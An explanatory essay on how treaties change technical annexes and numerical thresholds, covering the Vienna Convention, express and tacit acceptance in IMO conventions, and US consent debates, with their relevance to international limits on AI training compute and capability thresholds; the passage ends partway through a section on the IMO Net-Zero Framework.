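# How treaties update technical lists and thresholds, and what that means for limits on AI

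## Why treaties keep lists and numbers in annexes, and the law on changing them

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that consent to it. In many treaties, the main text holds duties that the negotiators expect to last, such as a duty to control trade in dangerous chemicals. A technical annex holds the lists, numbers and methods that they expect to go out of date, such as the names of the chemicals. The annex often has lighter rules for change than the main text, and these rules vary by treaty. Under some, a new entry binds a state only after that state declares its consent. Under others, a state consents if it does not object by a deadline, and a few treaties allow a majority to bind the states that voted against. These designs reflect a disagreement about whose consent a change should need. That disagreement matters for AI because an international limit on AI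 would rely on numbers and tests in a fast-moving field.

### What goes into an annex

Treaties use annexes partly for convenience. The drafting manual of ITCILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre, explains that long lists, schedules and diagrams fit poorly in the body of a treaty. An annex still binds the parties as much as the rest of the treaty does, unless the text expressly provides otherwise.

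The larger reason for using annexes is that technical rules need frequent updating. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes and five sets of procedures. ICAO's *Annexes* describes many of them as constantly evolving. If every member state's parliament had to approve each revision, airlines would fly by rules that were years out of date.

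The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, sets out the duty to obtain an importing country's informed consent in its main text and lists the chemicals to which the duty applies in Annex III. The parties can add a chemical to the list without changing the duty. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution sets numerical caps on what each country may emit and lets the parties adjust them. The regulations annexed to a 1958 agreement on motor vehicle parts include test methods, which specify how a laboratory must test a part such as a brake before a government approves it for sale.

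Treaties usually limit what their annexes may contain. The Rotterdam Convention restricts its annexes to procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters, and Bangladesh's *Article 24*, a draft clause for a new convention, has almost the same wording for later annexes. These limits are looser than they look. Marciniak (2022), in *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance) w umowach zawieranych pod auspicjami Międzynarodowej Organizacji*, warns that technical matters can be important, because conventions often exist to set the standards in their annexes, and a new standard can cost a state money or intrude on matters that its constitution reserves for legislation. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, evidently saw this. They put each industrialised country's emission target in Annex B and required the written consent of the country concerned for any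 amendment to that annex.

### The default law

When a treaty has no amendment clause, general treaty law applies, which governments codified in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. For treaties with many parties, Article 40 also requires that all contracting states receive notice of a proposed amendment, and it gives each the right to take part in the decision on the proposal and in the negotiation.

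Under paragraph 4 of the same article, an amending agreement does not bind an existing party that does not join it. The old text still governs relations between a state that joined the amendment and one that did not, because article 30 bases their mutual rights and obligations on the treaty to which both are parties. Unless it declares a different intention, a state that joins the treaty afterwards is bound by the new text toward states that accepted the amendment and by the old text toward the rest.

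Article 41 covers modification, in which two or more parties change the treaty among themselves alone. They may do this if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits it, they may do it only if the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or a provision on which the purpose of the whole treaty depends. They must normally notify the others. A commentary chapter, *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, calls the line between amendment and modification clear in theory and difficult to handle in practice. This seems right, since an amendment that most parties accept and a few refuse has roughly the same effect as a modification among the parties that accept it.

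The default protects each state's consent, but it leaves a treaty with two sets of rules in force at once. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, gives an absurd example. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child agreed to enlarge its supervisory committee from ten experts to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in November 2002, after two thirds of the parties had accepted it, and under the convention it bound only those that had. Read literally, this meant the committee would have eighteen members for some states and ten for others. The parties treated the amendment as binding on everyone, which was sensible, though a government could have objected that the text didn't allow it. For clarity, the handbook recommends clauses that bring an amendment into force for all parties at once, but it acknowledges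 that these may cause some states difficulty under their domestic law.

Article 40 of the Vienna Convention applies "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", and that phrase is the legal basis for every special procedure for annexes. Marciniak, of the Polish foreign ministry, explains how this applies to tacit acceptance, the rule under which silence until a deadline counts as consent. Under the Vienna Convention, a state is expected to declare its consent to an amendment. Tacit acceptance reverses this but is still lawful, because articles 39 and 40 apply only where the parties have not agreed on something else. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the convention, wrote only basic rules because it knew how varied the practice was.

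The same reasoning applies to a clause that lets one objection block a change for everybody, and to a clause that lets a majority bind the minority. By ratifying a treaty with either clause, a state consents in advance to changes that nobody can yet describe. The Vienna Convention leaves negotiators to settle the political question of whether such general consent is worth as much as consent to a particular number.

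Treaty drafters have good reason to settle the amendment procedure at the start. A convention that ICAO (2025) reviewed has no amendment mechanism, so the reviewers had to use general treaty law and the practice of other agencies to work out how it could be changed. Adding a better procedure later is also difficult. In 2005 the parties to a European protocol on persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that stay in the environment for a long time, asked a group of lawyers to compare ways of amending it. The resulting paper for the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *Mechanisms for Amending the Protocol on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2006), notes that any new procedure would itself be an amendment. Under the old procedure, it would need consensus and then ratification by two thirds of the parties, and even then it would apply only to those that ratified.

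### From proposal to national law

A change to an annex begins with a proposal, and the drafters must decide who may make one. Under the Kyoto Protocol any party may, and the secretariat must circulate the text at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Under the original 1958 text of the vehicle parts agreement, only countries that applied a regulation could propose changes to it. The parties must also decide how much to put in one proposal. Covering four chemicals in a single amendment saves paperwork, but UNECE's lawyers noted that a state that dislikes one of them may then withhold ratification of all four.

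Expert review usually comes next. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, the head of the treaty organisation has 60 days to assess how a proposed technical change would affect the rest of the treaty. A smaller council of states must then examine whether the change really is administrative or technical and make a recommendation. This examination gives the council a good deal of power, because a change that fails the test has to go through the much heavier procedure for ordinary amendments. The chemical weapons schedules change by a similar route.

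Adoption is the vote or consensus that settles the text, but it does not yet bind anyone. The pollutants protocol requires consensus among the parties present, meaning that none of them formally objects, so an absent party cannot block adoption. Under the Kyoto Protocol, three quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an annex if efforts to reach consensus have failed.

Acceptance is a state's consent to be bound by the adopted text, and drafters have to decide whether silence counts as consent. It does under tacit acceptance but not under express acceptance. The 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, whose annex lists other treaties, uses a tacit rule for adoption and an express rule for acceptance. A proposal to add a treaty counts as adopted unless a third of the parties object in writing within 180 days, but the addition then binds only states that formally ratify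 it.

When silence counts as consent, states need a way to refuse a change, and a refusal can have one of two effects. An opt-out frees the state that makes it and leaves the change binding on the others. The Kyoto Protocol allows this only for annexes added to the original two, A and B, and only within six months. A blocking objection stops the change for everyone. Under the 1958 vehicle text, an objection within three months from a single country that applied the regulation was enough. UNECE's lawyers observed that with an opt-out each state keeps full control over whether to be bound, although it must act to stay out. That is legally correct, but in practice the burden probably falls hardest on small ministries that have many treaties to watch.

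The Stockholm Convention, a worldwide treaty on the same kind of pollutants, lets each state choose how new entries in the main lists become binding on it. When joining, a state may declare that new entries will bind it only if it ratifies them. Otherwise, the opt-out procedure applies.

Entry into force is the date from which the change binds the states that have accepted it. A short interval between adoption and entry into force makes the treaty quicker to respond, but governments need some of that time to pass laws and instruct inspectors. Governments remain responsible for this last stage, national implementation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), whose conventions rely heavily on tacit acceptance, has no power to enforce them, and IMO's *Conventions* states that enforcement is up to the governments.

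Drafters also need a fallback rule for when states fail to agree. Usually the old number or list simply stays. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, one rejection within eighteen months prevents an amendment from taking effect automatically, and a UN council may then decide whether to call a conference. Negotiators could instead write a limit that tightens every year unless the parties vote to keep it unchanged. That would change who gains from deadlock, because a state that likes the existing number has a strong reason to stall under the usual rule but little reason to do so if the limit tightens by default.

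### Five states and one number

An invented treaty illustrates the differences. Five states, A to E, share a lake, and the treaty allows each of them to discharge 100 kilograms of mercury into it a year. A, B, C and D want to cut the limit to 50 kilograms, but E refuses. Four votes out of five are enough to adopt the change unless the table gives another rule.

| Procedure | What E does | States bound by the 50 kg limit |
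|---|---|---|
| No amendment clause, so the Vienna Convention applies | Stays out of the amending agreement | A, B, C and D |
| Express acceptance, in force once two thirds accept | Nothing | A, B, C and D |
| Tacit acceptance with an opt-out | Sends a notice before the deadline | A, B, C and D |
| Tacit acceptance with a blocking objection by any one state | Objects before the deadline | None |
| Council recommendation that stands unless a state objects | Objects before the deadline | None until the full conference decides |
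| Decision by consensus that binds every party | Formally objects at the meeting | None |
| Adjustment by two-thirds vote | Votes against | All five |

An adjustment is a change to an existing number that binds all parties by decision, with no acceptance by individual states.

Three of the procedures give the same result if every government acts promptly, but different results if one is slow. Suppose E dislikes the new limit but forgets to answer. Under express acceptance it keeps its limit of 100 kilograms, whereas under tacit acceptance it must come down to 50. Now suppose D voted for the cut but its parliament never ratifies it. Under express acceptance the amendment needs ratification by two thirds of the five states, which means four. It has only three, so the new limit binds nobody. Under tacit acceptance D's inaction counts in favour. Under the Vienna default, if the amending agreement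 has no clause on its entry into force, article 24 makes it wait for the consent of every state that negotiated it, which may well include E.

The share of parties needed to block a change also matters. If it is a third, E is only one of five parties and needs an ally.

The old limit allows a total of 500 kilograms a year into the lake. That total falls to 300 if E stays out of the new limit, and to 250 if the new limit binds all five. The adjustment looks best by this measure, but only if E remains in the treaty and complies, because E has no limit if it withdraws.

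### Compute, chip speed and capability

Limits on AI would need the same kinds of annex material. The most common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Chips perform enormous numbers of these operations to train an AI model, and a training compute threshold limits the total.

That total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in operations per second and often abbreviate in almost the same way. Take round figures. A developer runs 10,000 chips, each rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, for 100 days, and gets 40% of the rated speed out of them in practice. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

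10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8,640,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Half as many chips running for twice as long would reach the same total compute, so a training compute threshold restricts a training run whatever the speed of its chips. A limit on chip speed restricts the hardware, however its owner uses it.

A capability threshold is a limit defined by what tests show a model can do. A hypothetical example is a limit on models that can break into a defended computer network without human help in half of their attempts.

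A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, from the number of chips and the planned days. But compute is only a proxy for the abilities people worry about. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability out of fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold lets through increasingly capable models. Drafters would also need to specify how to count operations, including whether later rounds of training count towards the total and whether low-precision arithmetic counts in full.

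A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but it cannot be checked until a model exists, and the result depends on the tester. A tester who gives the model poor tools or too few attempts may wrongly report that it falls below the threshold. The annex would have to contain a list of tasks, a pass mark and a test procedure, and changing any of these could move the limit even if the wording of the main duty stayed the same.

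## The case for asking every state to accept each change expressly

A training run of 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the size worked out above, would be legal under a treaty that set its limit at 10<sup>26</sup> and illegal if the parties cut the limit to 10<sup>25</sup>, even if nothing else in the treaty changed. Supporters of express acceptance argue that if a number determines what a country's companies may build, agreeing to the treaty largely meant agreeing to that number. A new number therefore amounts to a new agreement, whichever part of the text contains it. They conclude that each state should have to accept the change expressly, and that neither its silence nor other states' votes should count as its acceptance.

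The argument applies to looser limits as well as tighter ones. A state may have accepted burdensome duties because the original limit was strict. If a majority later raises the limit, that state still has the duties but loses some of the protection it joined to get.

Silence is also weak evidence of consent. A government may say nothing because it agrees, because it is too divided to answer, or because nobody read the notice. More seriously, tacit acceptance moves the decision from the legislature to the officials who handle the treaty. A government often has to ask its legislature before it can accept a change expressly, but to accept one tacitly it only has to do nothing. A majority vote that binds the minority can take the decision out of the country.

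In *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, McGinnis (2009) objects on democratic grounds to international bodies whose decisions take direct effect in US law. He argues that American voters cannot control such a body by themselves, that its work is harder to see than a domestic agency's, and that undemocratic governments may influence its appointments and decisions. Similar worries probably explain why the Kyoto Protocol requires express consent to changes in emission targets, and why the Stockholm Convention lets states choose the same rule for new chemicals. The question of express consent also came up in the dispute over the IMO's Net-Zero Framework for shipping emissions.

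### What it has cost in time

Shipping has the longest record of express acceptance, and most of it is discouraging. In October 1971 governments adopted amendments to the 1954 convention on oil pollution at sea that would have limited the size of tankers' cargo tanks. The amendments have never entered into force, according to the entry *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* in the legal database i-law.

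The convention's amendment clause was tougher on dissenters than this outcome suggests. An amendment could pass with two-thirds majorities in the IMO's safety committee and in its Assembly of all members. It then needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties. Twelve months later it would bind every party except those that had declared their refusal. If an amendment was especially important, governments could decide that any party still refusing a year after it took effect would lose its place in the convention. But neither rule applied until two thirds of the parties had accepted the amendment. The failure may be partly due to the new pollution convention of 1973, which gave governments less reason to finish accepting changes to the old one.

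The 1960 Safety of Life at Sea convention had the same trouble repeatedly. Governments adopted amendments to it in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, and by the IMO's account none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Six failures in a row suggest that the problem was the procedure rather than the content of any one amendment. In 1974 governments put all the amendments into a new convention, with a tacit procedure for later changes to most of the technical annexes.

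The IMO's founding convention still uses express acceptance. Under i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993*, an amendment enters into force twelve months after two thirds of the members accept it. It then binds all members, including those that never answered, although a member can give notice of withdrawal during the first 60 days of that period. This is weaker than requiring every state's acceptance, because up to a third of the members can be bound by a change they did not accept.

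Even so, the amendments of 4 November 1993 that enlarged the IMO's governing Council did not enter into force until 7 November 2002. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, Papua New Guinea sent the 107th acceptance on 7 November 2001. That evidently completed the required two thirds and started the fixed one-year wait.

A second enlargement, adopted by the Assembly on 8 December 2021, is going more slowly. It would expand the Council to 52 states, lengthen members' terms and recognise three more languages as authentic for the convention. The IMO put the requirement at 117 acceptances from 175 members. The United Nations list for these amendments contains 35 acceptances, and a United Nations notice records one more, from Jamaica, on 8 July 2026, which leaves the total 81 short. The 1993 amendments had 58 acceptances the same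 length of time after their adoption.

| Calendar year after adoption | Acceptances of the 1993 amendments | Acceptances of the 2021 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 7 |
| Second | 19 | 16 |
| Third | 11 | 8 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 |
| Fifth | 25 | 1 by 8 July |

At the average pace since adoption, the remaining 81 acceptances would take about ten more years. The recent pace is much slower, but the 1993 amendments also slowed down before picking up sharply in 1998, so a forecast from these figures would be unreliable. Changes to a council's size are also a poor test of how quickly states accept urgent amendments. Delaying them makes no ship less safe, so a ministry can reasonably deal with other things first. The safety amendments of the 1960s did worse, and they are closer to what an AI treaty would need.

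### Why two thirds becomes harder to reach

A convention usually enters into force after a fixed number of ratifications, but an amendment needs acceptance from a share of the current parties. If a convention takes effect with 15 ratifications and amendments need acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, an amendment needs 20 acceptances when there are 30 parties and 100 when there are 150. This is why, as the IMO explains, amending an early convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force. Amending the IMO's founding convention required 107 acceptances in 2001 and 117 in 2021.

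If new members accepted amendments as promptly as old ones, two thirds of 150 states would take about as long to accept as two thirds of 30. A popular treaty slows down because it attracts states with less at stake or with fewer officials to deal with it. The 1993 amendments loosely fit this explanation. Denmark and Monaco accepted within three months, while landlocked Malawi and Azerbaijan were among the last five states needed to reach the requirement. Portugal was also among those five, even though it has a long coast and a capable foreign ministry.

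When each change needs express acceptance, a state that forgets about an amendment holds it up as much as a state that dislikes it. Opponents can therefore delay an amendment without persuading anyone or even stating their opposition. Such delay matters a good deal for a fixed limit on training compute, which weakens with every year that the states take to revise it. The number that each state agreed to would stay in place, but it might no longer give the protection the state wanted.

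### Consent at home

Domestic procedure accounts for some of the delay. In the United Kingdom, ministers can ratify a treaty without a vote in favour, although since 2010 a statute has let the House of Commons block ratification by voting against it. Britain accepted the 1993 IMO amendments in September 1994, ten months after their adoption, and the United States followed in October 1998. But a parliamentary system does not guarantee speed. Italy took until February 2000, and neither Britain nor the United States is on the list for the 2021 amendments.

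The American rules are more demanding. As the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018) explains, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, although Congress can authorise the president to make some agreements without it. With all 100 senators present, 34 can stop a treaty. Presidents therefore have good reason to prefer easier procedures for later changes, which senators have good reason to distrust.

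Koplow (1992) predicted in *When Is an Amendment Not an Amendment?* that changing arms control agreements without the Senate would cause the next serious constitutional fight over foreign policy. The previous fight was over the Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences. Biden, then a senator, and Ritch, a Senate committee aide, defended the Senate's rejection of the theory behind that attempt.

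Koplow's prediction soon proved right. The Clinton administration negotiated a new dividing line between defences against long-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty restricted, and defences against shorter-range missiles, which it did not. The administration planned to put the line into effect as an "agreed statement" in a joint commission. *Clinton is Bypassing the Senate on the ABM Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that this would be illegal without Senate consent. Heritage also opposed the policy itself, but its point about the procedure is fair, because a technical definition can settle which weapons a treaty restricts, much as a pass mark could settle which AI models are restricted.

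The executive branch had a legal answer even for substantial changes. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) advised that Congress could authorise the president to change an arms control treaty substantially without Senate consent to a new treaty. According to the text on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, Congress can change a treaty's effect in domestic law by statute, and the other parties can agree to change the international obligation. Together these steps have the same effect as an amendment. This weakens the claim that the Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote for every important change, but the president still needs Congress to pass the authorisation.

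### The pesticide case

The most useful American ruling concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, whose parties can make binding adjustments to its phase-out schedules, required developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes. After a deadlock in 2003, the parties allowed it 8,942 tonnes in March 2004, of which 7,659 could come from new production and imports and the rest from existing stocks. They also said that each country's procedures should take its available stocks into account.

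The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule authorising the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency should have subtracted existing stocks, kept those stocks for critical users and checked whether a smaller total was feasible. The claim depended on whether the parties' decisions were law that an American court could enforce.

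In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol did not have the force of law in the United States. Judge Randolph wrote that if they did, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided that constitutional question by reading the protocol's exemption clause as an "agreement to agree", whose results were political commitments. Randolph compared it to a treaty on saving fuel. If the parties' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he wrote, nobody would think that American law had changed.

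The ruling is narrow. Both sides accepted that the decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on adjustments. Judge Edwards, concurring, called the holding "precise and limited" and relied on the protocol's wording and the nature of the decisions, without using the constitutional argument. The court also decided only what American judges could enforce, so the decisions could still bind the United States internationally. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, a lawyer who had served on the US delegation wrote that he had never heard anyone suggest the decisions entirely lacked legal force.

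That possibility is a problem for anyone who wants quick changes, because a new threshold could bind a state under international law while its own regulator has no power to enforce it and its courts ignore it. Skipping the legislature at the start may only delay its involvement until the regulator needs new powers.

### How far advance consent reaches

Defenders of simplified procedures reply that the legislature has already consented, because it read the amendment clause before approving the treaty and could have refused. In the United States, for example, the Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", so Congress accepted adjustments as part of the protocol before anyone had written them. According to a summary in a Georgetown Law list, Jean Galbraith goes further in a 2012 article, arguing that the Senate may consent to a treaty before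 its negotiation. If she is right, advance consent to a later number under an existing treaty should be easier to defend.

McGinnis also ends up close to this reply, despite his objection. He would let international bodies make decisions with direct effect in American law if two thirds of the Senate had first approved the arrangement by treaty. That vote would be required at the start rather than for each change. He draws support from *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which the Supreme Court in effect required a clear statement in US law before it would give an international court's judgment domestic effect. General words about updating an annex might not meet that standard.

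Congress has been more cautious when legislating on a particular substance. For methyl bromide, it told the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and not to be stricter, even though the general definition of the protocol included later adjustments. Congress may have been protecting growers, who had no comparable substitute for the pesticide.

The reply is convincing for small changes but much less so for large ones. Suppose a legislature approves a training compute limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and lets the parties revise it. The legislature would have expected revisions such as one to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A revision to 10<sup>23</sup> would cover training runs a thousand times smaller than the original limit, possibly including many by developers who had no reason to follow the first debate. The same clause authorises both revisions, so the legal consent is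 equally valid, but the legislators probably had only the first kind in mind.

A legislature can set limits on what it approves in advance, as the Senate did for New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons. The treaty created a commission that could agree on "additional measures", and New Paradigms Forum's *Crying Fowl?* points out that the commission could also change the treaty's protocol. Goldsmith and Rabkin, two American law professors, objected that officials could use the commission to amend US obligations without returning to the Senate or the Russian parliament.

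The Senate's resolution approving the treaty answered part of this objection. Under the committee's version, as Goldsmith describes it in Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*, any new limit on deploying missile defences would count as an amendment needing Senate consent, even if the commission had agreed to it. The president also had to consult the leaders of the Senate's foreign relations committee before the commission considered any additional measure, to discuss whether it was really an amendment. Goldsmith, who had shared the original worry, called these restrictions extraordinary. They protected the subject senators cared about most and left routine changes to the commission. On other subjects, though, the president only had to consult, so senators could object to a measure they thought too large for the commission but had no power to block it.

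## Tacit acceptance in the maritime conventions

Delegates wrote tacit acceptance into the IMO's main conventions in the early 1970s, after seeing safety amendments fail because too few states replied. They concluded that once a qualified majority of states has adopted a technical change, any state that does not respond should be treated as having accepted it.

Supporters of the rule point out that a state has several chances to resist a change. It receives the text at least six months before the committee discusses it, can argue and vote in the committee, and has at least ten months after adoption to object. They argue that a government that uses none of these chances has little ground to complain that nobody asked it. If a ministry leaves its notices unread, they say, somebody has to bear the burden, and tacit acceptance puts most of it on the inattentive state rather than on the states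 that wanted the change.

Under the rule, shipyards also know when a new standard will begin and can design for it, and port inspectors can apply one standard to ships from many countries. According to the IMO, amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

None of this does much to answer the objection about legislatures, because a parliament can tell its ministry to object to an amendment only if it hears of the amendment in time.

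### The steps in SOLAS

Article VIII of the 1974 Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), which Acts Online's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reproduces as a schedule to a South African statute, sets out the procedure. A government sends its proposal to the IMO's Secretary-General, who must circulate it to all IMO members and all parties to the convention at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. The committee then meets in an "expanded" form, open to all parties to the convention, including those that do not belong to the IMO.

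Adopting an amendment requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties present. In a convention with 150 parties, a meeting of 50 could adopt an amendment with 34 votes, or fewer if some delegations abstained. This is a theoretical minimum, but it shows that much of an amendment's support can come from states that never voted for it.

The Secretary-General then sends the adopted text to all the parties for acceptance. The acceptance period lasts two years unless the committee, again by a two-thirds vote, set a different period of at least one year when it adopted the amendment. The amendment fails for everyone if, during this period, more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted when the period ends, and it enters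 into force six months later.

A state that objects without enough allies to block the amendment is not bound by it. However, the parties that accepted the amendment no longer have to honour the objecting state's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Ships carry these certificates to prove in foreign ports that they meet the convention's standards, so the objecting state's shipowners may face trouble there.

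Article VIII has a milder option for governments that need more time. Before an amendment enters into force, a state can exempt itself for up to a year, or for longer if two thirds of the committee allowed this at adoption. The other parties must continue to accept its certificates during that time. The article also limits changes to the structure of ships to those whose construction begins after the change takes effect, unless the amendment expressly provides otherwise. This probably removes a good deal of opposition, because owners do not have to rebuild existing ships.

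Tacit acceptance does not apply to amendments to the treaty's articles or to Chapter I of its annex. These need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and they bind only the states that accept them. Chapter I contains the general rules on surveys and certificates, which determine each state's duties to inspect ships and to recognise other states' certificates.

### MARPOL and the choice it leaves to the committee

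MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, has annexes for different kinds of pollution, such as oil, sewage and air pollution (Annex VI). Article 16 sets out how the convention is amended, and its text is in Acts Online's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986). The normal procedure for amending the annexes is similar to that of SOLAS but can be slightly faster.

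| Step | SOLAS annex, except Chapter I | MARPOL annexes, normal procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation before the committee considers the text | At least 6 months | At least 6 months |
| Adoption | Two thirds of parties present and voting, with a third of all parties present | Two thirds of parties present and voting |
| Acceptance period | 2 years, or another period of at least 1 year | At least 10 months, at the committee's choice |
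| Blocking objection | More than a third of parties, or parties with at least half of world tonnage | At least a third of parties, or parties with at least half of world tonnage |
| Entry into force | 6 months after acceptance | 6 months after acceptance |
| Shortest time from adoption to entry into force | About 18 months | About 16 months |

A MARPOL party can opt out in two ways before an amendment enters into force. It can declare that it does not accept the amendment, or it can give notice that the amendment will need its express approval. The second option suits a government whose parliament has to vote, because the government can postpone its decision without rejecting the amendment. In either case, the amendment takes effect for the other parties on schedule.

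Article 16 of MARPOL treats a state that declines an amendment as a non-party for the purposes of that amendment. But Article 5 requires parties to give ships from non-parties no more favourable treatment than their own. Ships whose flag state has opted out may therefore still have to meet the new rule whenever they enter the port of a state that accepted it. A government that strongly opposes an amendment gains far more by blocking it for everyone than by opting out.

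MARPOL still requires express acceptance for changes to its articles, changes to its protocol on arbitration, and the addition of a new annex. Two thirds of the parties must accept the change, and their combined fleets must make up at least half of world tonnage.

Article 16 also lets the committee require express acceptance for an ordinary annex amendment. The committee must make this choice when it adopts the amendment, which then binds only the states that have declared their acceptance. The clause does not state what majority the choice requires, even though it determines whether a government's silence counts as acceptance. Under SOLAS, the committee can extend the deadline for amendments to the technical chapters but cannot require express acceptance.

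### Why tonnage counts

Gross tonnage measures the enclosed volume of a ship. Under the objection rule, a ship's tonnage counts toward its flag state, the country where it is registered. Owners often register ships in countries where they do no other business. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register well over a third of world tonnage, so with one or two other large registries they could block an amendment that every other party wanted.

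This power has a practical defence. Flag states inspect ships and issue their certificates, and a safety rule that half the fleet ignored would achieve little and give the ships that ignored it a cost advantage. But a coastal state with no merchant fleet has no weight under the tonnage test, even though it may suffer most from an oil spill. The test also gives influence to governments that may answer mainly to foreign shipowners who could move their ships to another registry.

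Under tacit acceptance, a state's tonnage counts only toward blocking an amendment, and the state must object in writing for it to count. Blocking is easier under MARPOL's express procedure, because an amendment never takes effect if states with more than half of world tonnage do nothing, however many other parties accept it.

### The routine record

Most amendments are accepted this way without public attention. At its 70th session, in October 2016, the Marine Environment Protection Committee, which handles MARPOL, adopted a system for collecting data on ships' fuel consumption. The published IMO resolution set the date of acceptance at 1 September 2017, a few days past the ten-month minimum, unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of world tonnage, objected first. Too few objected, and the rules entered into force six months later, on 1 March 2018, including for governments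 that had never responded.

Some changes are even smaller. At its previous session, the committee had amended the abbreviated legend to a procedure for rating the hazards of chemicals, a change that a parliament would probably not want to debate. The IMO resolution used the same formula, with acceptance on 1 March 2017.

SOLAS amendments can take much longer to enter into force if the safety committee chooses. The committee considered one set of amendments at its 96th session, in May 2016, and set acceptance for 1 July 2019 (UK government treaty series, 2020). That put entry into force at 1 January 2020, more than three and a half years after adoption. The delay is deliberate, and shipowners and shipyards know the date from the start.

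The committee can also move quickly. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The committee adopted new rules for such ferries in April 1988. The rules took effect on 22 October 1989, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. That is about as soon as Article VIII permits.

No single official total covers all the amendments that states have made this way, and a count would depend on whether one resolution with twenty changes is one amendment or twenty. The i-law list begins with five sets of SOLAS amendments from 1981 to April 1989, all in force by February 1992, and continues after that. These five sets alone completely reverse the 1960 convention's record. The IMO's account of the procedure describes the 1974 convention as modified on numerous occasions and mentions no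 amendment that objections blocked. The i-law list contains only amendments that took effect, so it cannot show whether any were blocked.

Committees try to avoid adopting a text that a third of the parties might reject, so proposals with weak support are probably dropped before adoption. A record with no blocked amendments would therefore be good evidence that the procedure is quick, but little evidence of how many silent governments were content with the result.

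### What the Net-Zero Framework would require

The hardest test of tacit acceptance so far has been the Net-Zero Framework, a proposal to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships. It would add a new chapter to MARPOL Annex VI, so Article 16 applies to it as it did to the fuel data rules. In 2023 the IMO's members agreed on a non-binding strategy to cut annual emissions by at least 20% by 2030 and 70% by 2040, compared with 2008. The framework was supposed to supply the binding rules.

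It has two main parts, which Il Nautilus' *Shipping* (2026) describes as a global fuel standard and a mechanism for pricing emissions. The standard would limit a fuel's greenhouse gas intensity, which is the amount of gas emitted per unit of energy, from the fuel's production to its burning. The rules would cover oceangoing ships above 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85% of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

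Each year would have two targets, one looser and one stricter. A ship that missed either would have to make up the difference, mostly by paying into a central fund. A ship that beat the stricter target would earn credits. The fund would reward ships that use fuels with zero or nearly zero emissions. In the text of April 2025, the targets for 2028 were 4% and 17% below the 2008 intensity level. The initial price was $380 for each tonne of emissions above the looser target and $100 for each tonne between the two.

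If a ship's fuel is exactly as dirty as the 2008 average, then for every 100 tonnes it emits in 2028, 4 tonnes are above the looser target and cost $1,520. Another 13 tonnes lie between the two targets and cost $1,300. The total is $2,820, or about $28 per tonne emitted. The cost per tonne rises as the targets tighten, and the looser target alone goes from 4% below the 2008 average in 2028 to 30% below it in 2035.

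Clean fuel is expensive enough for these prices to matter. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) reports that sustainable methanol in Singapore cost $48.47 per gigajoule in October 2026, compared with $22.78 for conventional fuel oil. Low-carbon fuels supplied less than 1% of the energy mix, although the IMO's target for 2030 is at least 5%.

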